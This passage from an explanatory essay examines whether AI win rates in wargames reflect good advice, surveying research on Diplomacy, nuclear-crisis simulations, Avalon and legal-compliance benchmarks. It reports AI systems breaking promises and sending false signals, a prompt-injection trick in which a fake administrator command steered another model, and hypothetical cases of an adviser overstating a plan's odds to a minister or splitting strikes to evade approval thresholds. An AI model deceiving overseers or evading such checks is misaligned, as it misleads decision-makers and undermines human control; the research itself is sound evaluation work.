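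Cicero's design may explain the promise to England. Its honesty controls were strongest for moves in the current turn, and its intents for later turns came from a model that imitated human players, who often lie in Diplomacy. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) argues that Cicero deceived because it pursued goals through dialogue in a game where revealing hostile plans puts a player at a disadvantage. A review before the project began would not have flagged it as deception research, since nobody intended to build a deceptive system.

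These examples show that Cicero did deceive people, but they don't show how often it did so or how much its lies contributed to its score.

### Cicero's words and Cicero's moves

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, set out to measure both. They ran 24 games in which people knew that at least one opponent was a program, and Cicero won 20. Copies of Cicero filled 99 of the 168 seats, so a Cicero would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good. In that case, 20 or more wins would happen only about 1 per cent of the time. Cicero also finished with far more territory than people did when playing most of the seven countries.

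To find out whether sending messages helped, the researchers had seven copies of Cicero play each other in 180 games. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. In some games the messages were normal, in others only those about moves got through, and in the rest Cicero sent random messages from old games. The best kind of message gained a player only 0.2 more supply centres (the territories that decide the game) than random messages did, and the confidence interval included zero. Playing France instead of Russia gained a player 2.8 centres. The results evidently depended mostly on tactics, although messages might matter more with human partners, who may not plan as Cicero does.

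Wongkamjan and colleagues asked the human players to enter their planned moves before each round of negotiation. A suggestion counted as successful persuasion if the player later made the suggested move and it wasn't in the original plan. People succeeded in 21.1 per cent of their attempts to persuade other people. Cicero succeeded in 10.9 per cent of its attempts to persuade people, and people succeeded in 8.6 per cent of their attempts to persuade Cicero.

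Cicero also seems to have broken its word less often than people did. A program that compared messages with moves flagged a broken commitment in 0.76 per cent of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5 per cent of people's messages to each other. These rates are rough, because about half of the flags were wrong and the program missed broader deceptions such as a false offer of alliance. But they suggest that Cicero was fairly honest by the standards of Diplomacy players, though it sometimes deceived them.

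The players, however, suspected a lie in 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages and 7.1 per cent of those from other people. Their suspicions were little better than chance. In the messages between people, senders marked 45 as lies and recipients suspected 162, but only five messages were both. Random guessing would have caught about three.

People also lied more to Cicero than to each other. About 5 per cent of their messages to Cicero were lies, compared with about 2 per cent of their messages to other people. The paper gives lower rates, 3.7 and 0.6 per cent, because it divides both counts by all the messages that people sent. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people expected Cicero not to hold a grudge. A government that relied on a well-known AI system might likewise be told lies that its human officials would not be told, and a win rate from anonymous games would not reflect them.

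### Promises from ordinary language models

Newer experiments use general-purpose language models that were not specially trained for Diplomacy. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) observes that many of these experiments focus on who wins, with little analysis of the negotiations.

In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) measured both game scores and broken promises. Each model played France against six copies of a small model. For four of the models, another language model picked out France's promises in eight games and checked them against the orders France gave next. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35 per cent of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51 per cent, but their average game scores were almost the same, at 39.5 and 40.6, with margins of error of about three points. Someone comparing only the scores could not have told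 that Kimi-K2 was much less reliable.

Some of the apparent betrayals were probably mistakes rather than lies, though. The models broke 66 to 76 per cent of their promises to support another player's unit, but only 10 to 30 per cent of their promises to stay neutral. Support requires a correctly written order, which the models often got wrong, while staying neutral requires no action. The judging was also uncertain, since three versions of the judge, all based on the same model, agreed only moderately.

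To test how easily a model can be deceived, Duffy and colleagues gave Turkey six hostile neighbours, all played by Mistral-Small, and told Turkey to win them over. Lies and apologies worked better than reasoned argument. In another version, Turkey could insert a fake administrator command ordering the reader to obey. This worked in 31 per cent of attempts, compared with 11 per cent for lies. Newer models may resist this crude trick, but a wargame in which players can only move pieces cannot test whether they do.

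Exchanging messages may also have lowered one model's score. Without messages, OpenAI's o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points. With messages, its lead shrank to 0.65 points, which could easily be luck. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3's good relations with its neighbours made it less likely to take their land, in which case the score penalised o3 for being a good ally.

### Signals in the nuclear tournament

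In the tournament between Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini, every model announced a move on each turn and separately chose one. Payne counts the two as matching if they were within 50 points on the escalation ladder. They matched about 70 per cent of the time overall, with GPT-5.2 at 75 per cent, Claude at 72 and Gemini at 50. Claude's figures varied greatly with how far it went:

| Level of Claude's action | Matched its signal | Less than announced | More than announced |
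|---|---|---|---|
| Below 200 (mostly conventional) | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| 200 to 500 | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| Above 500 (nuclear campaign) | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Payne interprets this as cunning, with Claude building trust when little was at stake and then doing more than it had announced. The table probably exaggerates the contrast. At the bottom of the ladder, a diplomatic protest and a cross-border raid are only 50 points apart, so announcing one and doing the other would count as a match, while neighbouring steps higher up are usually at least 75 points apart. The table also sorts turns by what Claude did instead of what it announced, which picks out the turns on which it went unusually far.

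It is also unclear whether the false signals could fool anyone. Payne describes a turn order in which each side sees the other's signal only on the next turn, together with the action the other side actually took, although another passage treats signals as communication within the turn. If the first description is right, a false signal could not mislead the opponent about the move it announced. It could only affect the sender's reputation, which the opponent would judge from a perfectly accurate record that no real government has of its enemy.

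The simulator hid only whether an escalation was accidental. Claude noticed that an opponent might mistake its accidental escalation for a deliberate policy, and considered using that mistake as cover for its next step.

GPT-5.2 won one game after Gemini had learned to discount its threats. On turn 18, GPT-5.2 announced a nuclear threat but carried out only a conventional attack, and Gemini predicted another conventional move on turn 19. GPT-5.2 then ordered exactly the nuclear strikes it had announced, and an accident turned them into all-out war. The decisive move therefore involved no false signal, though Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 had meant its earlier restraint to mislead. In another game, Claude made a similar mistake when it was close to victory, taking GPT-5.2's failure to carry out a threat as a sign of weakness.

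Payne believes that deception helped Claude and GPT-5.2 win. That is plausible, but the simulator rewarded escalation whether or not a player had announced it, and this alone might explain their wins. Gemini's signals were the least reliable, and it won the fewest games. Still, the scoring did little to discourage deception. Opponents rated Claude's recent signals highly credible 51 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.2's 52 per cent of the time. A developer who trained a model to win this game could end up with one that uses its government's public statements to hide its plans, which many governments would not want.

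### What lost trust costs

A one-off game doesn't charge a player for the trust it destroys. Suppose Aldia can break a ceasefire and raise its chance of keeping Merrow by 20 percentage points, but Borra will then refuse ceasefires in every later crisis, which costs Aldia four points each time. If there is always a probability p of another crisis, the expected later cost is

4 × p / (1 − p)

The expected future gain from keeping the ceasefire is zero when the game ends after one crisis, 4 points when the probability of another crisis, p, is 0.5, and 36 points when p is 0.9. Keeping the ceasefire becomes the better choice once p passes about 0.83. Scoring single games sets p to zero, so breaking the ceasefire always looks right.

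Cicero's planner had the same limitation. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, it accounted for how messages would affect moves in the current turn, but not Cicero's relationship with the other player over the rest of the game.

Designers can make trust matter by letting players meet repeatedly and remember each other. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026), five copies of GPT-5.1 played 50 games of Avalon, in which two secretly evil players try to sabotage the team's missions. After each game, the players learned everyone's role and wrote notes for the next game. The two players with the best reputations after 20 games joined 46 per cent more mission teams in later games than the two with the worst. Part of that difference may be luck, because the others would write more favourable notes about players who happened to draw good roles more often.

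Memory did not stop the models from deceiving each other. An evil player let early missions succeed and then sabotaged a later one in nine of 12 games when the models had more time to think, and in 36 per cent of a larger set of games with little thinking. A good reputation is valuable partly because a player can exploit it once, so longer games may teach a capable model to choose when to do so.

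Players have no reason to protect their reputations in a crisis they know is the last, just as in a turn they know is the last. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) avoids this problem by telling models representing two nations that their dealings will end without warning. Before each choice, the models exchange one short, non-binding message.

A player that refuses to make peace may have reasons other than distrust. In *Age of LLM*, players accepted only three of 46 proposed ceasefires, possibly because they feared a surprise attack. But they also accepted only one of 14 peace offers, even though peace ended the match immediately and left no chance of betrayal. Peace counted as a draw, which was worth one point, while a win was worth three. If a defeat was worth nothing, any player that rated its chance of winning above one in three could expect more points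 from fighting on.

### Misleading the minister

None of these games includes someone to advise, so their win rates can't show whether a system would be honest with that person. This is worth checking because, in some experiments that Park and colleagues review, older chatbots tended to agree with whatever view the user had expressed, and in others, a model's explanation of its answer left out the real reason for it.

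A win rate could even reward lying to the minister. Suppose an AI system proposes plans for Merrow, and the minister, who wants to avoid casualties, approves an attack only if it has at least a 70 per cent chance of success. The system finds an attack that would succeed 60 per cent of the time, while waiting would keep the town 50 per cent of the time. If the system reports 60 per cent, the minister waits and the win rate is 50 per cent, but if it reports 75 per cent, the minister attacks and the win rate rises to 60 per cent. An evaluator could catch this by running the approved plans many times in the simulator and comparing how often they succeed with the chances the system reported.

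## Does a win rate count politics, law and civilians?

An adviser can report its win rates honestly and still lead a minister to a plan the minister would hate. Suppose Borra has taken Merrow and Aldia has two plans for retaking it. Plan A, which bombards the towns along Borra's supply road, wins 80 per cent of its simulated games and kills 10,000 civilians on average. Plan B spares the towns, wins 74 per cent and kills 500. A list ranked by win rate puts plan A first and leaves out the civilian deaths.

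### The price of six points

Plan A is the right choice only if a chance of winning that is six percentage points higher is worth 9,500 lives. At that rate, turning certain defeat into certain victory would have to be worth about 158,000 lives (9,500 ÷ 0.06). A minister who thinks a town and a bridge are not worth that many lives should choose plan B.

One way to bring the deaths into the score is to give them a weight, w:

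score = probability of winning − w × expected civilian deaths

If the minister would accept up to 100,000 deaths for a certain victory, w is 1/100,000. Plan A then scores 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 and plan B scores 0.74 − 0.005 = 0.735, so B comes first. If the minister would accept 200,000, A scores 0.75 and B about 0.74, so A comes first.

Many people would rather not decide how many deaths a higher win rate justifies. They can set a hard limit instead, for example by rejecting every plan with more than 1,000 expected deaths and picking the highest win rate among the rest. But this rule ignores any difference in deaths below the limit. Suppose the limit is 5,000 and an AI system finds plan C, which wins 75.5 per cent of games and kills exactly 5,000 people. The rule ranks C above B, accepting 4,500 more deaths for 1.5 percentage points. That rate is equivalent to 300,000 deaths for a certain victory,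 and anyone who accepts it should have preferred plan A. A system that searches thousands of plans for the highest win rate will often find plans like C, which gain a little in win rate by raising deaths to the limit.

Analysts can also leave the win rate unadjusted and report the deaths beside it. The minister then doesn't need an exact weight for deaths, and only has to decide whether victory is worth more or less than 158,000 lives. This works well for two plans and one kind of harm. With 1,000 plans, somebody has to draw up a shortlist, which requires either a weight for deaths or a limit on them.

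Average deaths can also mislead. Plan B's average of 500 could mean about 500 deaths every time, or a 1 per cent chance that the war spreads and kills 50,000 people. A government might accept 500 deaths but refuse a small chance of catastrophe, so it may want to limit that chance as well.

American forces have required senior approval for strikes above a threshold of expected civilian deaths, instead of forbidding them. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, cites a legal scholar's study of leaked documents and testimony. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a strike expected to kill 30 civilians needed approval from the defence secretary or the president. In Afghanistan in 2008, the threshold for urban strikes was reportedly 35. Such a rule keeps a person responsible for the hardest choices, but an AI planner that scores better when it avoids delays might learn to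 propose two strikes with 20 expected deaths each to stay below the threshold.

### The SIGMA games on Vietnam

Political costs are harder to score than deaths because people outside the battle may impose them. From 1962 to 1967, the Pentagon ran the SIGMA games, in which senior officials tested American strategies for Vietnam. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) lists the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, and the head of the Air Force, Curtis LeMay, among the players. The Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* describes an April 1964 game with three teams of about 15 people. The umpires decided outcomes by their own judgment, so they could take Congress into account.

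The American team repeatedly tried and failed to bomb North Vietnam into giving up. In SIGMA II-64, played in September 1964, American planes destroyed every North Vietnamese target on the game's original list, but troops kept infiltrating the South. The Americans would have won if the win condition had been destroying those targets.

The two sides had different aims. Schneider and Ganz quote the communist team of 1962, which aimed "to win even though it might take years", while the Americans seemed to want only not to lose. That game's lesson was that American troops, once sent, would stay for a long time. The report on SIGMA I-64 warned that the strategy would need strong backing from Congress and the public. In 1966 the umpires thought that public opinion might matter more than the American team had assumed.

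The umpires also made the players respond to the effects of bombing on opinion abroad. According to the Hoover Institution, in one scenario the North Vietnamese leader Ho Chi Minh went to the United Nations with photographs, some possibly fake, of civilians suffering under American bombs. A simulator that only calculates damage to bridges would have left this problem out.

The real bombing went much as the games had suggested. In *Bombing as a Policy Tool in Vietnam*, Biles used the American government's own studies to examine the intense bombing of 1965 to 1968, and found that it had met only one of its five main goals. The bombing did serious harm to North Vietnam, but it did not stop supplies from reaching the South, break the North Vietnamese government's will or force it to negotiate.

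Some officials took the games seriously. In *Letter From the Under Secretary of State (Ball)*, George Ball asked the secretary of state in May 1964 why they were considering air attacks when a recent game had shown that such attacks didn't work. Colleagues had told him that the game was crude and covered only 60 days. This did not wholly satisfy him, because nobody had applied the game's lessons to the new plans. Others rejected the games altogether. LeMay's side complained that the games underrated airpower, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara thought they put human emotions above rational calculations of damage.

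McNamara was right that an umpire's view of public opinion is only an opinion. The games also got things wrong. SIGMA II-64 ended with American air strikes on China, which never happened. People also tend to remember the wargames that came true. But the warning about bombing recurred in games with different players and scenarios, and the calculations McNamara preferred left out the things that decided the war.

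Including politics can also leave leaders with no plan they like. *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (Kempster, 1985) describes a government study that included a wargame and predicted growing opposition at home. Robert Johnson, the official who ran the study, later said policymakers felt they had no alternative to escalation because they expected a negotiated peace to lead to a communist takeover. His own committee couldn't suggest a strategy that would have prevented a takeover.

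### Two Cold War games at RAND

RAND had already seen how much the treatment of politics can change a game. In the mid-1950s, its mathematicians and its social scientists each built a "Cold War Game" about the US-Soviet rivalry. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) reconstructs both games from the archives. The mathematicians greatly simplified the world so they could analyse their game with numbers. The social scientists wanted players to deal with history, culture and psychology, and gave them much more freedom.

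Players used nuclear weapons several times in the mathematicians' game. In one session the two superpowers opened with hydrogen bombs, and the third player, an artificial "Middle East", then occupied them both. No one used nuclear weapons in the social scientists' game. One of its organisers wrote that players felt a crushing responsibility, and that people who had called for bold policies in print became as cautious as the governments they had criticised.

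Humans rather than machines played both games, and Emery attributes the contrast between them to realism. On this account, players who felt how serious a decision was used their moral judgement, even though they never argued in moral terms. A lack of realism could also help to explain why nuclear weapons appeared in nearly all of Payne's games between language models, which were very abstract too.

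The two games differed in their rules as well as their realism, so we can't isolate the effect of realism. The mathematicians' version may have made a nuclear attack a good move. Emery accepts that fear for their own side could have restrained players as much as ethics did, but thinks self-interest alone would have produced restraint in both games. That argument holds only if nuclear war did equal harm to the players' own side in both games. A simple experiment would keep the rules fixed and vary only how vividly the game describes the consequences.

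### An AI plays Russia

If some of a wargame's political content comes from its human players, replacing them with AI may remove it. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes how George Mason University's National Security Institute tried this in November 2025. Fifteen defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries played against Russia, whose decisions came from ChatGPT 4.0, by then an old model. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform with a naval escort anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard.

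The designers' prompt assigned each Russian institution a level of influence, with Putin's regime at the top, and told the AI to subtract a penalty for escalation. The penalty was the average of three risks: retaliation by NATO, disapproval by China and instability at home. This gives Chinese disapproval the same weight as NATO retaliation, a judgement about Russia that another expert might dispute.

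The AI played a competent and recognisable Russia. When Norway tried to board the platform, it sent armed coast guard vessels, protested to the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression. The attachés disagreed about whether to press on or hold back, as they would against a good human opponent.

Four specialists on Russia also reviewed the AI's moves, and they and the attachés found that the moves didn't reflect how Russia's leaders behave. The AI never made a nuclear threat, used a private channel between heads of state or reacted out of humiliation. Its ministries worked together perfectly, whereas real Russian operations suffer from corruption, shortages and a failure to pass bad news to the top. Wolfe attributes the lack of volatility partly to the escalation penalty, which rewarded caution, and partly to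 language models' tendency to produce reasonable, consensus-style answers.

Nobody counted wins in this game. If planners ran it a thousand times with the same adversary and counted NATO's victories, the win rate would measure how often NATO beats a Russia that never overreacts. A plan that humiliates the Russian president might therefore score very well.

The institute could add a rule for humiliation, as Wolfe suggests, but would then have to decide how strong to make it. Expert opinion was the only check on the AI's behaviour, and the experts differed widely on some points. Wolfe concedes that validating such an adversary is inherently difficult.

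### Strikes on hospitals and power stations

The law of war sets some absolute limits and also requires weighing civilian harm against military advantage. Under a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, forces may attack only military objectives (the rule of distinction), so bombing a hospital full of patients is illegal however much it would help. An attack on a military objective is also illegal if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage (proportionality). Planners must take all feasible precautions to keep civilian harm low.

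The death toll alone therefore can't show whether a plan is legal. Plan B's 500 deaths could all come from one deliberate attack on a refugee camp. An evaluator has to record what a system attacks and why, as well as how many people die.

Drinkall did this with three older models, in 90 simulations of an air war. In each, one model played six countries for 14 turns and picked up to three actions per country per turn from a list of 30. The list included five strikes on civilian targets and five on "dual-use" ones such as railways and power stations, which serve both civilians and armies and are sometimes lawful targets. These are the results:

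| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 | LLaMA 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with a strike on a civilian target | about 33% | 17% | 67% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 1.5 | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 16.8 | 14.8 | 17.4 |

Even LLaMA chose civilian targets only about 1.4 per cent of the time, but six countries could take up to 252 actions in a simulation, and two-thirds of LLaMA's simulations included at least one such choice. The difference between LLaMA and Gemini is too large to be due to chance, though the difference between GPT-4o and Gemini could be. Drinkall concludes that when an armed force chooses a model, it also chooses how much legal and moral risk to accept.

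To estimate harm, Drinkall assigned each type of target a number of deaths based on three real attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average estimated deaths per civilian or dual-use strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. That is below the 30 deaths that required high-level approval in Iraq, but the many strikes on bridges and power stations pulled the average down. Every civilian target on the list was well above that threshold, and the lowest was an airport at 64.

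Half the available actions were some kind of strike, which may have encouraged the models to attack. The simulations also had no win condition, so they can't show whether a model that spares civilians wins less often.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, come closer to that question by scoring tactics and legality separately. They turned 136 conflicts since 1945 into anonymous scenarios and had nine models write a plan for each. Three language models then graded the plans. Tactical quality, from 0 to 1, covered choice of targets, use of forces, timing and the survival of one's own troops, and gave no points for protecting civilians. Legal compliance was the share of legal tests that a plan passed, using checklists from three experts in military law. Averaged over all the scenarios, the scores were:

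| | Tactical quality | Legal compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.84 | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.79 | 89% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.77 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.71 | 82% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.69 | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.65 | 76% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.22 | 35% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.19 | 39% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.17 | 31% |

The two rankings are almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.98. This is the best evidence here that a tactical score can also indicate legality. The link is plausible because a model that processes a scenario accurately will identify both the enemy's guns and the hospital behind them. However, no simulator ran the plans, so the tactical score is the graders' opinion, not a win rate. The same graders also produced both scores, and three of the nine models graded their own plans.

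The link between tactical quality and legal compliance did not hold when Li and colleagues compressed the three smallest models, storing their internal numbers less precisely so that they would run on weaker hardware. Going from 16 bits per number to 8 lowered Qwen3.5-4B's tactical quality only from 0.19 to 0.18 but cut its legal compliance from 38.5 to 27 per cent. The other two small models also lost about 12 points of compliance, while their quality fell by 0.04 or less. Among the large models, a difference of 0.05 in quality corresponds to only three or four points of compliance. All three small models were too poor at tactics for their plans to be useful. But an army that compressed a better model to run in a vehicle, and then retested only its tactics, could miss a similar loss of compliance.

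Asking five of the models to reason before answering had the opposite effect, raising compliance by an average of 3.8 points and tactical quality by only 0.02. Li and colleagues found that models that wrote out their reasoning were more likely to check whether a target was protected.

However, a plan can mention the law without obeying it. In one scenario, rebels hold a building that shares a courtyard with a crowded maternity hospital. DeepSeek-V3.2's plan included a section on humanitarian law and forbade tanks to fire explosive shells at the building, because it might collapse onto the hospital. But the plan also told snipers to shoot the fuel cans on the rebels' vehicles, which Li and colleagues point out could set off fuel and ammunition right beside the patients.

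### The same crisis in Japanese

In the experiment where models advised a country on the last move of a nuclear board game, the prompt didn't mention civilians or ethics, so any value the models placed on the enemy's population came from the models themselves. Touchent found that this value can depend on the language in which a model reasons.

In the position where its country was already sure to win, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched less often when it had to reason in Japanese. The full test also varied the language of the prompt, with 30 runs of each combination, and Sonnet recommended a launch this often:

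| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt in English | 93% | 37% |
| Prompt in Japanese | 80% | 7% |

The win rate would have been 100 per cent in all four cases, so it could not have revealed the change in advice.

In the losing position, where only a nuclear launch could win, harsher advice raises the win rate. Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90 per cent of runs in English and 43 per cent in Japanese, so switching to Japanese more than halved its win rate. In one Japanese run, Opus concluded that defeat was certain without nuclear weapons, called their use a moral line and accepted defeat.

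Even within one language, Sonnet launched less often when it used moral words. When it was winning and reasoned in English without special instructions, it launched in 1 of the 13 runs where it used words such as "civilians" or "genocide", and in 11 of the 17 where it didn't. Touchent notes that this doesn't prove the words caused the restraint, since a model produces its reasons and its decision together.

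Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons centres on their victims, and that the models absorbed this in training. That is plausible but untested, because nobody outside the companies can inspect the training data. The effect was also far from universal, as five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language. When winning, Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in 13 per cent of runs in Japanese and 53 per cent in English, but in every run in French and Portuguese. In an even position, Portuguese raised Opus's launch rate from zero to 30 per cent. Opus also translated all the prompts, so small differences in wording may have contributed.

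So a minister couldn't rely on prompting the model in Japanese as a safety measure. But two allied governments could put the same crisis to the same model in their own languages and get opposite advice. Telling the model how much the government values a civilian life might make its answers more consistent. An evaluator could test that by adding a sentence to the prompt and repeating the experiment.

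### Who chooses the values?

A simulation can include politics, law and civilians. A designer can add a civilian population to the Merrow game, forbid attacks on hospitals and end the game if Aldia's parliament withdraws its support. Writing these things into a program has an advantage over leaving them to an umpire, because critics can see them. *New Methods for Strategic Analysis* (Levin and Builder, 1982) described a RAND system that automated an entire political-military game, including the leaders. The reasons for the machine players' actions were explicit and repeatable, so people could debate them. LeMay might have found it harder to dismiss the SIGMA games as biased if he could have changed the weight given to airpower and run them again.

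But somebody still has to choose the weights. In the 1950s, RAND's social scientists argued that the mathematicians' game still relied on judgement, which was now hidden in the variables. The weight on civilian deaths in a national wargame is a political decision, and an elected government should make it, not the contractor who writes the software. Leaving those deaths out of a simulator is also a decision, because it sets their weight, w, to zero.

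The long-run political effects of a plan are even harder to judge, because they depend on unknown facts as well as values. Armed forces can't rehearse how a parliament will feel after three years of war. Many of these effects also appear after the game ends. Ball's colleagues complained that 60 days was too short to judge the bombing of North Vietnam, and the Merrow game stops after ten.

These effects can easily reverse a ranking. Suppose that sparing the supply towns under plan B would give Borra time to bring in an ally and raise the chance of a wider war by between 1 and 10 percentage points. If a wider war would kill 200,000 civilians, this adds between 2,000 and 20,000 expected deaths to plan B's 500. Plan B remains less deadly only if the increase is below 4.75 points (9,500 divided by 200,000). Bombarding the towns could equally bring the ally in, which would count against plan A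 instead.

A simulator can calculate all of this to any number of decimal places. The minister can decide whether victory is worth 158,000 lives, and voters can disagree. But nobody has the data to tell whether sparing the towns would raise the risk of a wider war by three percentage points, raise it by six, or lower it.

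## Does a strong player give good advice?

Simulated brigades carry out their orders exactly, but real troops may carry out an adviser's plan badly, so the best plan in a simulation may not be the best advice.

Suppose a system has two plans for holding Merrow. One is a night counter-attack in five steps, which wins 85 per cent of the time if every step goes right and 20 per cent if any step fails. The other is to dig in, which wins 60 per cent of the time even if the troops do it clumsily. Simulated brigades never miss a step, so the counter-attack ranks first. If real troops get each step right with probability q, its chance of winning is

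0.20 + 0.65 × q⁵

When q is 0.8, this comes to 41 per cent. The counter-attack is better advice only if the troops get each step right more than about 91 per cent of the time. A good adviser to a badly trained army would recommend digging in, even though that plan has the lower win rate in simulation.

### The stronger engine was the worse partner

Chess players know the problem of copying a computer's move and then failing to find the right follow-up. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) measured it with two existing programs: Leela, a superhuman chess engine, and Maia, which imitates human players. The study mostly used a version of Maia that plays like someone in roughly the bottom fifth of players on an online chess site.

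Each side in the games was a team of one strong program and one Maia. In the first type of game, a coin toss before every move decided which partner would make it, and the two could not consult. In the second, called "hand and brain", the strong partner named a type of piece, such as a knight, and Maia chose the move. The second type is closer to advice because the weaker player makes the final choice.

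Hamade and colleagues built three programs to replace Leela as the strong partner. One of them, Expector, looks a short way ahead and allows for the chance that Maia will make the next move. It scored 14 per cent alone against Leela in ordinary chess, counting a draw as half a win, but Expector and Maia scored 66 per cent against Leela and another Maia in the coin-toss game. A second program, Tree, searches ahead using only Maia's judgement of moves and positions. It scored less than 1 per cent alone against Leela, but 60 per cent as the "brain". Each result comes from at least 1,000 games, so luck can't explain the reversal.

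The advantage came from differences in how well Maia played. In the coin-toss games between Leela's team and Expector's, Leela was still the better player, with an average move that lowered its side's winning chance by 1.16 percentage points, compared with 1.37 for Expector. But Maia's average move lowered it by 4.21 points on Leela's team and only 3.37 on Expector's, a difference four times as large. Part of that difference arose because Expector was good at luring the opposing Maia into mistakes, which wins games but doesn't help a partner.

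Expector and Tree did well because they took account of what their partner was likely to do next. Being weak is not enough to make a program a good partner, because a second Maia in the senior role did not bring the same advantage. Their partner was unusually easy to predict because each program contained a copy of Maia, but no adviser has a copy of the minister. The partners also couldn't talk, whereas a real adviser can explain the follow-up in advance. Still, the experiment shows that ranking programs by how often they win alone can put the best partner last.

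### Cicero as an adviser

Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, turned Cicero, Meta's strong negotiating program for the game Diplomacy, into an adviser. Their system calculated what Cicero would do in a player's position and showed the player those moves, messages or both, but players made their own decisions.

The experiment covered 12 games with 41 players, some of whom had never played Diplomacy. On every turn, the researchers randomly gave each player no advice, advice on moves, advice on messages, or both. They estimated how each setting affected how many supply centres the player gained or lost that turn, allowing for the player's country and experience and the stage of the game.

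Having no advice was associated with a loss of about 0.05 centres a turn. That would add up to one centre over 20 turns, in a game that a player wins by holding 18. Advice on moves had a slight positive effect, and advice on both moves and messages had the largest, but advice on messages alone was associated with worse results.

These effects are small compared with the luck in the game. The experiment had 1,070 player turns, or about 270 for each setting. If players' gains vary from turn to turn with a standard deviation of 0.7 centres, the difference between two settings has a standard error of about 0.06, which is larger than the 0.05 effect that Gu and colleagues found. But changing the setting every turn may hide some of the benefit, because a player who learns something from advice on one turn still knows it on the next.

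Players seldom accepted what the program suggested:

| | Advice on moves accepted | Advice on messages accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 32.6% of 872 | 6.3% of 1,413 |
| Experienced players | 6.4% of 2,807 | 3.4% of 2,912 |

Gu and colleagues think that just reading the advice can help, for instance by showing a novice what an attack might look like. Many players also sent messages that closely resembled the suggested ones without formally accepting them. Novices who received both kinds of advice did better than beginners usually do. In four of the five games with such novices, they finished with more centres than they started with, and only one novice was eliminated across the five games. These results are encouraging, but five games are too few to show how much the advice contributed.

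The advice also had a fault that would not show up in Cicero's win rate. When a player wanted an alliance with a neighbour, the program sometimes recommended moves that the neighbour would see as hostile. Gu and colleagues suspect that the advice served Cicero's intentions more than the player's. Players willing to give up some territory for a partner therefore found it less useful.

### Business advice in Kenya

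Few experiments have measured the real-world results of AI advice. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, first released in 2023, Nicholas Otis and colleagues randomly assigned Kenyan entrepreneurs to receive either an AI business mentor on WhatsApp or a standard business guide. The mentor ran on GPT-4, a leading model at the time.

On average, the AI mentor made no difference to how the businesses did. But businesses that had been doing well before the trial improved by about 15 per cent, while those that had been doing badly got about 8 per cent worse. One possible reason is that the two groups brought different problems to the AI. Another is that they chose among its suggestions and acted on them differently.

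This looks like the opposite of the Diplomacy result, where beginners seemed to benefit a great deal. One explanation may be that the Kenyan advice left more for the recipient to work out. A novice could enter Cicero's moves exactly as written, and they were nearly always reasonable. A shopkeeper told to advertise more has to decide whether that suits her shop, how much to spend and when to stop. If so, advice to a government is closer to the Kenyan case, and a minister with poor judgement might do worse with an adviser than without one. Current models are much better than GPT-4 and may give struggling owners more useful advice, but their higher scores in games wouldn't establish that.

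### Good at explaining, bad at playing

A system can also be better at helping players than at playing. On 28 November 2025, NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway, which trains military headquarters, tested language models in a wargame called Frontlines of Rasputitsa. The centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) reports that the AI first played a complete game by itself, telling a coherent story but making critical procedural errors. It then assisted human players by explaining rules, interpreting what they wanted to do and helping to decide outcomes. It taught well but was often inaccurate in execution. It followed the rules much better when the designers gave them to it in a more structured format.

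The centre gives no figures for the improvement, but an evaluator who had looked only at the first phase might have rejected a useful teacher. Such a teacher also poses a risk, because the players who most need the rules explained are the least likely to notice when the AI breaks them.

Gu and colleagues note that earlier studies conflict on whether an AI's explanations help people make decisions. In some studies they helped, but in others people relied on them even when the explanations were wrong. A win rate can't show which effect an adviser's explanations will have, because a player doesn't have to explain its moves.

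An adviser also has to suit the person it advises. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared experts and language models in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the two groups agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness depended on whether the researchers had them act out a discussion among the players or asked only what the team would do. The models also failed to reflect differences in the players' backgrounds and preferences.

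Nobody knows which of the 21 actions were right, so the disagreements don't prove that the models would have given bad advice, and the models are old. But an adviser is hard to rely on if its aggressiveness changes with the format of a meeting. One that can't represent the difference between a cautious minister and a reckless one will also struggle to predict what either will do with its plan. The ChatGPT-based Russia in Wolfe's Arctic wargame similarly played competently but lacked the personalities of real leaders.

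### The Air Force's planning sprints

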